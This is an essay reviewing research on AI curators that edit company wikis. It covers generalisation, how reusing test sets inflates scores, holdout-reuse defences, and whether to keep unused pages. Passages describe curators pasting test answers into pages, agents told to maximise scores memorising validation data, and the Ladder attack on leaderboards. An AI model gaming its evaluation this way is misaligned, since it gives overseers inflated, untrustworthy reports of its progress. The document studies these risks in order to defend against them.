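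*Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) built a library of skills for using phone apps from 87 tasks and tested it on 30 others. The agent found an existing skill for 16 of the new tasks and solved 12 of them, compared with 7 for an agent that had three attempts at each task but no skills. The sample is small, but the retrieved skill suited the task in 15 of the 16 cases, so a larger library didn't seem to make the search less accurate.

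A skill can even help on a different benchmark. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a skill for searching exhaustively before settling on an answer. It was developed on SealQA, a set of hard search questions, and raised accuracy on another set, BrowseComp, from 43.5% to 48.8%. That is about seven more correct answers out of 128, so the gain could be partly luck. When Piao and colleagues tested the EvoSkill method on their six benchmarks, it produced both the best retention (+3.4 points, on clinical programming) and the worst (−15.0, on spreadsheets), so the method alone doesn't determine whether a gain carries over.

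The most relevant positive result for a curator is in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite computer code and scanned pages so that a search system could find them more easily. They trained it on one set of queries and tested it on another, measuring how near the top of the first five results the right documents appeared, on a scale from 0 to 100. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the score was 58.4 for the original documents, 64.2 after rewriting by the untrained model and 67.9 after rewriting by the trained one. The model had learned a way of rewriting that it could apply to every document, including those no training query had asked about.

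Their reward also penalized the model when a rewritten document pushed down better results for queries it didn't answer. In a smaller experiment, including such queries raised the final score from 76.0 to 77.3. BREW's reward has no such penalty.

The rewrites adapted to the search system used in training. With OpenAI's smaller embedding model, rewrites by the untrained curator scored 53.3, while those by the curator trained for a Qwen model scored 52.2. The source of the training queries also mattered. On the scanned pages, training with labelled queries raised the score for the OpenAI model from 53.3 to 57.7, but training with generated queries raised it only to 54.3. A company that trains its curator on generated questions may therefore see much less improvement on its test queries than if it had used labelled ones.

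### Overfitting or too few questions?

Pan and Yu argue that their collection was undertrained. After one pass through the 100 questions, the new indexes covered 24.8% of the original documents, or about 0.25 percentage points per question. At that rate, about 400 different questions would cover everything. A second pass through the same 100 questions raised coverage only to 27.6%, because the curator had run out of new keys. Pan and Yu acknowledge that 400 is an extrapolation and probably too low, since the questions reach the largest keys early.

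They also tested an index of every entity in the collection, based on a method called HippoRAG and built without looking at any questions. Over all four groups, the reader's F1 was 0.706 with the original documents, 0.831 with the trained collection and 0.919 with the complete index. Wider coverage evidently did not ruin the search, which supports their argument. But the result also weakens the case for training on questions, because the better index didn't need any. The curator's advantage was that it used far fewer links, 1,913 instead of 196,112, and that may matter more when people have to maintain the pages.

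Training on more questions would not fix every problem in these studies. A curator that pastes in answers will paste in 400 if it gets 400 questions, which will help very little with new questions. More questions could help when a curator has written a rule without its conditions. For example, they could reveal that a postponed court case needs different treatment, but only if the training includes such a case and the curator narrows the rule instead of adding another.

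For most pages in a company wiki, weak results on new questions seem more likely to come from incomplete training than from harmful overfitting. A new page about travel will usually be retrieved only for travel questions, so it doesn't affect other answers apart from some crowding. Harmful overfitting is a greater danger for general instructions, which affect every answer, and for a curator that can delete. Both conclusions are tentative because Pan and Yu used invented documents and most of the other evidence concerns skills.

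An experiment on real company documents could separate the two explanations. Researchers would need a wiki with at least a year of dated staff questions, and would give the same curator separate copies to edit:

- one trained once on 100 questions
- one trained eight times on the same 100 questions
- one trained once on 800 different questions that include those 100

The researchers would also keep one copy unedited and fully index another without using any questions. The last two trained copies would go through the same number of editing rounds, so a difference between them would come mainly from the variety of the questions. The curator should be free to delete and merge pages, and the researchers should train each copy several times to see how much the results vary.

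The test would use real questions from after the training period. Before any editing, people would sort each question by its closest link to a training question: the same question, another fact from the same page, the same topic, or no relation. The questions unrelated to all 800 training questions matter most, because that group is the same for every copy. Pan and Yu's groups of 34 were far too small for this. If the edits change whether the answer is right for one question in ten, reliably detecting a three-point fall in accuracy takes about 870 unrelated questions.

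If incomplete training is the main problem, scores on the unrelated questions should stay level in every copy, and the copy trained on 800 questions should do best overall because it covers more topics. If overfitting is doing harm, scores on the unrelated questions should fall as editing continues. If they fall after eight passes through the same 100 questions but not after 800 different ones, that would mean repetition was the problem and fresh questions could fix it. If they fall in both cases, more questions alone would not be enough, and the curator's reward should include a penalty for crowding like the one Uzan and colleagues used.

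The researchers should also count the correct facts that each copy lost, including those that no question needed.

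## Can a test set be reused without losing its meaning?

A company that has paid experts to answer 200 staff questions will want to reuse those questions. But if a curator tries 50 versions of the documents and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because choosing the highest score favors versions that got lucky on those questions (an effect called regressional Goodhart). This happens even if the curator never sees the questions and no page copies an answer.

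### How choosing the best version inflates its score

Suppose all 50 versions really answer 80% of staff questions correctly. With 200 randomly chosen questions, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, so some versions will score 77% and others 83% by luck. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of K versions looks better than it is by about

inflation = κ × standard error,

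where κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for 4 versions, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 50 will therefore score about 86%, 6 points too high.

Giving every version the same questions reduces this noise, because a batch of easy questions raises all the scores and doesn't affect which version comes first. If any two equally good versions disagree on a share d of the questions, the standard error in the formula becomes √(d / 2n), where n is the number of questions. Versions with unrelated mistakes would disagree on 32% of the questions, which again gives 2.8 points. Edits to a few pages change far fewer answers. If d is 4%, the standard error is 1 point, and the best of 50 versions looks about 2 points better than it is.

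Keeping only the edits that seem to help adds to the bias when most edits do harm. If an edit truly lowers the score by 2 points and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the edit has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, it appears to gain about 1 point on average.

Hu and Tang measured these effects in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), using small language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points when 16 questions were reused, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 were. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias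 from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### When each score informs the next edit

A curator usually looks at the score for one version of the knowledge base before deciding what to edit next. Reusing a test set this way, called *adaptive reuse*, is riskier than testing 50 versions written in advance, because earlier scores on the test questions influence later versions.

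For k versions written in advance, the chance that any score is more than ε from its true value is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Allowing a 5% chance of failure gives a margin of

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n).

The number of versions appears only inside the logarithm, so testing more of them adds little error. With adaptive reuse, however, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack on competition leaderboards. A participant who knows none of the answers submits k lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each list kept agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list does well on the test questions but no better than chance on any others.

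An analyst can make the same mistake unintentionally. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst trying to predict random labels from 10,000 unrelated attributes. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training set and the holdout set, then combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule scored over 63% on the holdout set, though its true accuracy was 50%.

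The amount of feedback limits how much reusing the test set can distort the scores. If the feedback could have led the curator to at most N different versions, N replaces k in the formula. The table shows the margin for 50 versions, in points at 95% confidence.

| Feedback | 200 questions | 5,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None until all the versions are written | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| Only whether each version is a new best, with up to seven new bests | 23.5 | 4.7 |
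| An exact score after each version | 81 | 21 |

The middle row uses a formula from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). These margins hold for any curator, even one who deliberately games the test, so typical errors are much smaller. But with 200 questions, a guarantee for 50 rounds of exact scores is useless.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reveals as little about the holdout set as possible. Applied to a curator, it would work like this:

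1. The program scores a version on both the editing questions, which the curator can see, and the holdout questions, which it can't.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, the program returns the score on the editing questions. The curator learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, the program returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget B.
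4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With probability 1 − β, all the answers to m queries are within τ of the truth as long as the curator has overfitted fewer than B times. The number of holdout questions this requires is of the order of

[ln(m/β) / τ²] × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β) / τ))).

The budget therefore shrinks mainly when a query overfits. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. However, the constants in the proof are so large that answering 50 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, requires a holdout set of more than a million questions even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used less demanding ones with 10,000 holdout examples.

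### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm is simpler. The company chooses a step η. If a new score beats the best reported score by more than the step, the company reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the best reported score. With a step of 2 points, a curator whose best reported score is 80% and who tries versions scoring 79%, 81% and 84% would see 80%, 80% and 84%.

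With a suitable step, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3), however the curator chooses edits. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning competition, this version produced nearly the same rankings as the official leaderboard.

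With 200 questions and 50 versions, the Ladder's guarantee still allows an error of more than 50 points. The step is useful, though, because it blocks a simple way to discover test answers. A curator that knows a yes-or-no test question could write "yes" on a page and see whether the score rises by half a point. A 2-point step hides that change, but it also hides the gain from retitling a page when the new title helps one employee in a hundred.

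A company with several AI curators should give them one shared Ladder, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* finds that the number of questions needed grows with the number of accounts a participant controls.

The REUSE method, from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), reveals even less, telling the system that proposes changes only whether each change was accepted. It compares the questions a change fixed with those it broke, and divides a 5% chance of error among all the decision histories that could have led to that point. The researchers tested it on 200 rounds of changes to a program that classifies forest cover. With 2,000 reused examples, keeping the best-scoring change led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs, while REUSE accepted none, but the final gains were almost identical, at 7.04 and 7.02 points.

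REUSE would soon stall on a small test. With 200 questions, one candidate edit per round, and half of the error allowance spent on the accept-or-reject test, the first edit must fix eight questions and break none to be accepted. By round 50, after five accepted edits, the next must fix 43 and break none. A knowledge base already scoring 80% cannot meet that requirement, because it has only 40 failures left.

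### Why famous test sets held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for years with less damage than the worst-case theory suggests. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two popular image-recognition benchmarks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy on the new sets was lower by 11% to 14% for ImageNet and 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10, but attributes most of the fall to a difference between the old and new images. Models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and, as Bertran and colleagues recount, found little sign of substantial overfitting.

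Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by training 36,000 models and choosing their settings that way. Scores rose slightly, but the rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage. The researchers warn that comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned elsewhere is unfair. A curator's before-and-after comparison has this problem, because only the edited documents could have been fitted to the test.

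*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how unequal access can distort the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on language models. A few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would look about two standard errors better than it was. Data from the site also helped companies adapt their models to it, with relative gains of up to 112% on a test set of similar material.

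Bertran and colleagues suggest why ordinary reuse does so little harm. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, then summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly a sentence. A new agent given only that summary and the training data matched the original result to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A summary that short can't carry much information about individual test examples. Agents that learned only whether each model was a new best also did as well as agents that saw full scores.

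The results changed when the agents could read the validation examples, had instructions to maximise the score no matter what and, on some tasks, had data that made memorising easier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. New agents couldn't reproduce those gains from short summaries.

### A curator that can store the answers

Experience with ImageNet and Kaggle is only weak evidence that a company can safely reuse a test set for its wiki. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts typical machine-learning test sets at ten thousand examples or more, while a company may have 200 questions. Kaggle also withholds the test answers, whereas a curator that receives them can copy them word for word into wiki pages of any length.

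*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports the closest test of whether a test set can be reused. The system answered questions about Wikipedia and could change its memory or its rules for choosing paragraphs. A memory entry could contain a complete question and its verified answer. In each round, the system kept a change if it raised the score on the same 20 questions. After ten rounds, the average gain on those questions was 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after one round, and by round ten the score was 2.2 points below its starting point.

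The system stored an answer about a remix from a Lady Gaga album and later retrieved it for a question about a Korean group's debut album, because both questions contained the word "album". As a result, the system no longer selected the paragraph stating who had formed the group. Its answer stayed correct, but it cited the wrong evidence. The experiment used very few questions, and changes to the selection rules may have caused some of the damage. Still, it shows that when a system can store answers, reusing test questions can damage its later output as well as exaggerate its progress.

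The reassuring evidence probably applies best to a curator that makes general improvements and sees only occasional overall scores. A company could check whether the improvements are general by giving a new curator a short description of the edits, the original documents and the same outside sources, but no test questions. If the description is "retitle pages in the words staff use", the new curator should get a similar gain. The new curator needs the outside sources because some real improvements, such as adding a missing gym policy, involve details that don't fit in a short description.

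### Practical defences and their costs

| Defence | What it prevents | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed test, opened once | Any influence of the test on the edits | It can't guide the edits |
| Fewer or coarser scores | Learning individual answers from score changes | Small real gains go unnoticed |
| Fresh questions each period | Credit for answers stored from old tests | Experts must answer new questions |
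| Separate team that writes the test | A curator shaping its own test | Staff time, and scores can still leak information |
| Scoring new questions before the curator learns from them | Credit for answers the curator has already seen | The result covers many versions, not one |

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using the old one for development after each round. When a company switches to fresh questions, it should also run the previous version of the documents on them, because scores on two monthly samples of 200 questions could easily differ by 4 points by luck.

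A sealed test also has to be large enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving AI agents that releases only the overall pass rate on its hidden cases. In its largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 on 19 hidden ones. The hidden gain amounts to only two cases, though the paper treats the results as evidence of a general improvement.

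The last defence in the table is called *prequential evaluation*, short for "predictive sequential". The assistant answers each new question using the documents as they stand. Experts then grade the answer, and only after that may the curator learn from it. The score is

P = (1/T) × Σ u(reader(K_{t−1}, q_t)),

summed over T questions, where q_t is the question at step t and K_{t−1} is the knowledge base before the curator saw it. That question can't have influenced the version that answers it, so adapting to earlier scores doesn't inflate the result. A copy of the original documents should answer the same questions, in case the later ones are easier. If the copies disagree on 10% of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. The company should also look at recent results separately, because a long average can hide a bad edit made last week.

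Pan and Yu's curator also answered each training question before learning from it. During the first pass, its average score rose from 0.60 on the first 50 questions to 0.66 on the last 50. That gain is equivalent to three more correct answers out of 50, and the later questions may have been easier. Pan and Yu suggest training on live questions but didn't try it.

### What has been tested on knowledge bases

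Pan and Yu also kept their final test questions sealed and used 30 others to track progress. The Tencent Cloud researchers tested their edits to the agent's files on later tickets. These studies didn't run the same curator without sealed or fresh questions, so their results don't show how much this precaution helped.

Researchers have tested limits on feedback and stricter acceptance rules mainly on classifiers, instructions and agent software. The evidence is mixed on whether these methods produce better final systems. Gao and colleagues' statistical test cut the share of accepted changes that were harmful from 45.6% to 2.8% and gave the largest final gains on average. Hu and Tang found that stricter rules didn't reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher. These methods therefore seem more likely to make a score trustworthy than to improve the documents.

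A decisive test would start with one company's documents and several thousand expert-answered questions. Researchers would seal 2,000 of them and give the same AI curator separate copies of the documents, with 200 reused questions and one of these kinds of feedback:

- the questions, correct answers and exact scores
- exact overall scores only
- scores from the Ladder
- accept-or-reject decisions only

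A fifth copy would get fresh questions every round and the same total number of edits. The researchers would repeat all of this with ten different draws of the 200 reused questions, and once more with a curator told to maximise its score regardless of the consequences. They would open the sealed questions only after all editing had finished.

They would report each copy's true gain on the sealed questions and how far its reused score exceeded its sealed one. With ten draws, a 4-point gap should stand out clearly from sampling error, unless results vary a lot between runs. If exact overall scores produced little inflation even with the aggressive curator, a company could reuse its questions fairly freely as long as it hid them. If the copy with fresh questions improved much more than the others, paying experts to write new answers would be worth the cost.

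## What is the value of documents for questions nobody has asked?

A company could hold back 2,000 real questions for testing, replace them every month, and still learn little about what staff will ask next year. If it opens an office in Norway, changes its payroll system or has to comply with a new law, people will have questions that aren't in any log.

A test of past questions also can't show what most pages are worth. If the test has 200 questions and the wiki has 10,000 pages, the assistant will need only a few hundred of those pages to answer them.

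### How often the next question is new

A log contains some evidence about questions that aren't in it. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed with Alan Turing, is

chance that the next question is new ≈ N₁ / n,

where n is the number of questions in the log and N₁ is the number of question types that appear in it exactly once. If a company has logged 1,000 questions and 430 types appear once, the estimate is 43%.

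To see why this works, take each question out of the log in turn and check whether the other 999 include its type. For 430 of the questions, they don't, so the next question should also be of a new type about 43% of the time.

The estimate doesn't require guessing how many types exist, but it assumes that questions arrive independently and that the mix never changes. Under those assumptions, the typical error is at most about √(0.618/n), or 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 questions (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*). An existing page may answer a new question, so the assistant won't necessarily fail on it.

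Real questions don't arrive independently. An outage can produce 40 messages about the same fault in an hour. In the extreme case where everyone asked each question twice, no type would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be 0% no matter how many new questions were coming. *Just Wing It* (2024) warns that the estimate can have a constant bias when each observation depends on the previous one, and gives a corrected version for such sequences.

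Drift is a bigger problem for a company. A log from before a new law takes effect can't show how many questions the law will bring. The company can check how much drift matters by estimating the share of new questions from the logs up to June and comparing that estimate with the actual share in July.

The estimate also depends on how the company groups paraphrases. If 100 of the 430 types are rewordings of common questions, the estimate falls to 33%. If the company groups questions into broad topics like "travel", the estimate might fall to 2%. It seems sensible for a curator to treat two questions as the same type if the same passage answers both.

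### What an unused page is worth

Supporters of keeping such pages argue that the pages have *option value*, the value of being able to use something later, whether or not the need arises. Suppose a tax audit requires data from a payroll system that the company retired years ago, and the only person who knew how to restore it has left. A page of instructions would let someone restore it in an hour, while a consultant working without one might need two weeks. In an emergency, there may be no time to work out the answer.

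Stored material can also become useful as its reader learns more. In *AstronautBench* (2026), AI agents explored a world over eight loops and stored what they found. More than half of the gains in later loops came from answers backed by evidence the agent already had, though this is weak support because there was only one run per condition.

Opponents argue that someone has to review each page, and that an unreviewed page may mislead the next person who needs it. Extra pages also compete with other pages in the search, as they did in Pan and Yu's experiments.

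A company can put both sides into one formula:

net value per year = expected uses × value per use − upkeep − interference.

Interference is the harm that a page does to answers on other subjects. Here are three pages that nobody has used in the past year:

| Page | Expected uses | Value per use | Upkeep | Interference | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring old payroll data | 0.05 | $20,000 | $50 | $10 | $940 |
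| Moving to the Norwegian office | 20 | $30 | $100 | $20 | $480 |
| Setting up a discontinued printer | 0.1 | $20 | $10 | $180 | −$188 |

The Norwegian office has a 50% chance of opening and would bring 40 questions if it did. The assistant sometimes retrieves the printer guide for questions about current printers, which misleads six people a year at a cost of $30 each. A score based on last year's questions would give the curator no reason to keep the first two pages.

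For a page that doesn't exist yet, the company also has to recover the cost of writing it. Pan and Yu give the break-even point as

N* = C / (c₀ − c₁),

where C is the cost of the work and c₀ and c₁ are the costs of answering a question before and after it. They count costs in tokens, but the formula also works in dollars. If the Norwegian page costs $300 to write and saves $30 per question, it pays for itself after ten questions, leaving upkeep aside.

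Expected use is the hardest number to estimate. Even if nobody has opened a page for six years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one use every two years. One page's history is therefore not enough for a good estimate, and a company needs records of many similar pages over a long time. Libraries have such records for books.

### What libraries learned from unborrowed books

In 1969, Richard Trueswell popularised the "80/20 rule", which holds that about 20% of a library's collection supplies about 80% of its loans. He also found that 75% of the books on loan had been borrowed in the preceding year, according to Nash (2016) in *Richard Trueswell's Contribution to Collection Evaluation and Management*. So a library that kept only the books borrowed in the previous year would have lost about a quarter of its loans.

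The proportions vary a lot. In *Consortial Book Circulation Patterns*, O'Neill and Gammon (2014) studied a year of loans in more than 100 Ohio libraries with 28 million items and found that 7.2% of the titles accounted for 80% of the loans. Nash cites two studies of recently bought books in health sciences libraries, where the share of titles was 36% to 38%.

The University of Pittsburgh published the most controversial results in 1979. Allen Kent and colleagues found that 40% of the books the university's main library acquired in 1969 had not been borrowed by the end of 1975. They calculated that such a book had a one in 50 chance of ever being borrowed. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2016), a blog about academic publishing, the librarian Rick Anderson defended the 40% figure by showing that it was close to the average in a group of other studies. But those studies' results ranged from 14% to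 70%, and they covered periods from a few months to many years, so the match may be a coincidence.

Critics objected that people also use books without borrowing them. The Pittsburgh team had collected books left on library tables and found that readers had borrowed most of them at some point. Selth, Koller and Briscoe (1992) pointed out in *The Use of Books within the Library* that this was the wrong test, because researchers have to start with unborrowed books to learn whether those books are unused.

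For seven years, library staff at the University of California, Riverside, stamped the books left on tables. In a sample of 13,029 volumes, 11.2% had no loans but at least one recorded use inside the library. Selth and colleagues calculated that a million-volume library that discarded every book without a loan would lose at least 112,000 books that people had recently used. The true number is probably higher, since many readers put books back on the shelf themselves. A later study at Skidmore College, *A Statistical Analysis of Patrons' In-Library Information Consumption Behaviors of Print Materials*, also found that readers used some books often in the library but rarely borrowed them.

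A company makes a similar mistake if it counts only page views, because an assistant can answer from a passage without anyone opening the page. It should also count the passages that assistants and agents use.

Sargent (1979), in *The Uses and Limitations of Trueswell*, found a different fault, that Trueswell's definition of a library's core collection excluded new books nobody had had time to borrow. Trueswell had defined the core as the books borrowed at least once in a given period. At the University of Wisconsin–Oshkosh, Sargent counted a book as little used only if the library had owned it for more than seven and a half years and nobody had borrowed it in that time. Only about 12% of the books met both conditions. In a published reply, Trueswell (1979) complained that Sargent had relied on part of one early study.

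Sargent then looked at why people weren't using those 129 books. Only 27, such as old textbooks and earlier editions, had been superseded. Many of the others were specialised works that still contained unique information. Sargent suggested discarding or storing a book only if it was both unused and clearly superseded. In this sample, that rule would have removed about 2.5% of the books instead of 12%.

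The Ohio data give the best estimate of how often people need something that has long gone unused. A book that nobody had borrowed for ten years or more still had about a 0.75% chance of being borrowed in the next year, and that chance didn't fall much further as more years passed. The libraries had over seven million such books, so O'Neill and Gammon expected more than 50,000 loans a year from them. At that rate, a book's chance of being borrowed would exceed Pittsburgh's one in 50 within three years. The comparison isn't exact, because far more people could request the Ohio books, and some of those books had been borrowed before.

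If idle wiki pages had the same rate of use, a page that costs $10 a year to maintain would be worth keeping only if each use saved more than $1,333. The payroll instructions would meet that threshold, but most pages wouldn't. But it's a big assumption that wiki pages are used like library books, so a company should replace this rate with its own as soon as it can.

Whether a document counts as unused also depends on how many people can ask for it. *Ebook Rate of Use in OhioLINK* reports that readers across the Ohio consortium had used 96% to 99% of the Springer ebooks published from 2007 to 2014. At Bowling Green State University alone, the share did not exceed 38% for any publication year. A company should therefore check demand in all its offices before removing a page that one office never uses.

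Past use can also be a poor guide to what a collection should add. A mathematician who commented on Anderson's article recalled a librarian who ordered more of whatever people were already borrowing. The new books suited the faculty of 15 to 20 years earlier. The department had since replaced most of its algebraists with geometers, but the library had few geometry books to lend, so its records showed little demand for geometry. The selection improved once someone asked the current faculty what they needed. A curator that relies only on its own logs could likewise miss needs that its collection doesn't yet meet.

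### Ways to reward preparation

The simplest way to protect these documents is to limit deletion. O'Neill and Gammon recommend moving little-used books to cheap depositories, and a company can similarly move idle pages to an archive that the assistant searches only when the main collection has no answer. This prevents most of the interference while keeping most of the option value. Trueswell proposed returning any stored book that a reader requested to the core collection, and a company could easily adopt the same rule. The assistant may use an outdated page when no current one contradicts it, so it should state the page's date. Libraries have long stored books this way, but there seem to be no published tests with AI readers.

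Failed searches are an easy way to spot new demand early, and they can help everyone who asks after the first person. When a search fails, the answer may already be on an existing page, as it often was at Argonne. Failed searches don't show what people need once they have stopped asking.

For planned changes, experts can write the questions in advance. Before the Norwegian office opens, HR might write 20 questions about moving there and add them to the test. The company could weight these questions by the share of last year's questions that concerned things new that year. If that share was 15%, and the assistant scores 80% on ordinary questions and 40% on those about planned changes, the combined score is 74% (0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 40). Answering every question about the changes correctly would add nine points. The Consortium for Service Innovation would object that people predict needs badly.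 A company can test this by keeping the experts' questions secret and comparing them with what staff ask six months later.

A coverage target rewards the curator for having usable documents about everything on a list, such as every product, system and legal duty. Pan and Yu's results support broad coverage, since questions outside their indexes' coverage gained nothing, but the indexes only organised facts that were already there. A curator could meet a coverage target with empty pages. To prevent that, the company could count an item as covered only if the assistant correctly answers a few basic questions about it, checked against answers from someone other than the curator.

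An exploration budget reserves part of the curator's time, perhaps 10%, for pages with no evidence of demand. The company then records which kinds of page people use and adjusts the budget. Libraries limit their spending on unread books through demand-driven acquisition, listing thousands of ebooks in the catalogue but buying each one only after readers have used it enough. *Ebook Rate of Use in OhioLINK* summarises studies in which readers used 4% to 18% of the titles on offer over periods of four months to almost four years. A curator could similarly list a topic with a one-sentence description and links to its sources, and write the full page when someone first asks. That would avoid a lot of unnecessary writing, but it wouldn't work for emergency instructions.

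An archive and a log of failed searches cost little, so most companies could start with those. Expert questions make sense when a change is already scheduled. Coverage targets and exploration budgets are more speculative, because nobody has shown how much they help with questions that arise years later.

### Testing this over several years

Several companies could jointly select 6,000 pages that nobody had used for two years and randomly assign each to one of three groups. Researchers would leave the first group in the main search, move the second to the archive, and remove the third but keep copies. For three years, they would record every question and check whether a removed page would have answered any that went unanswered. Managers would exempt pages needed for safety or legal reasons, so the results wouldn't apply to those.

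At the Ohio rate, 2,000 pages would produce about 45 uses in three years, which is enough to estimate the average rate to within about a third, but not to value individual pages. The researchers can measure interference much more quickly by rerunning the same questions with and without the idle pages.

To test writing ahead of demand, the companies would list about 100 planned changes and randomly choose half. Experts and the curator would write pages for that half in advance, while the curator would write pages for the rest only after questions arrived. The researchers would compare the total cost of writing, answering questions and correcting mistakes over the next year. They could test coverage targets and exploration budgets by randomly assigning them to departments.

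A company with an old copy of its wiki can get a rough answer sooner. It could apply each deletion rule to a copy from 2021, then run the next five years' questions against what remains. This would miss any questions that staff had stopped asking. If the deleted pages would have answered only a few questions of little importance, and unused pages had made many answers worse, the company could archive much more aggressively. If a handful of the deleted pages would have saved more than all the upkeep, it should keep the old pages and work on making them easier to find.
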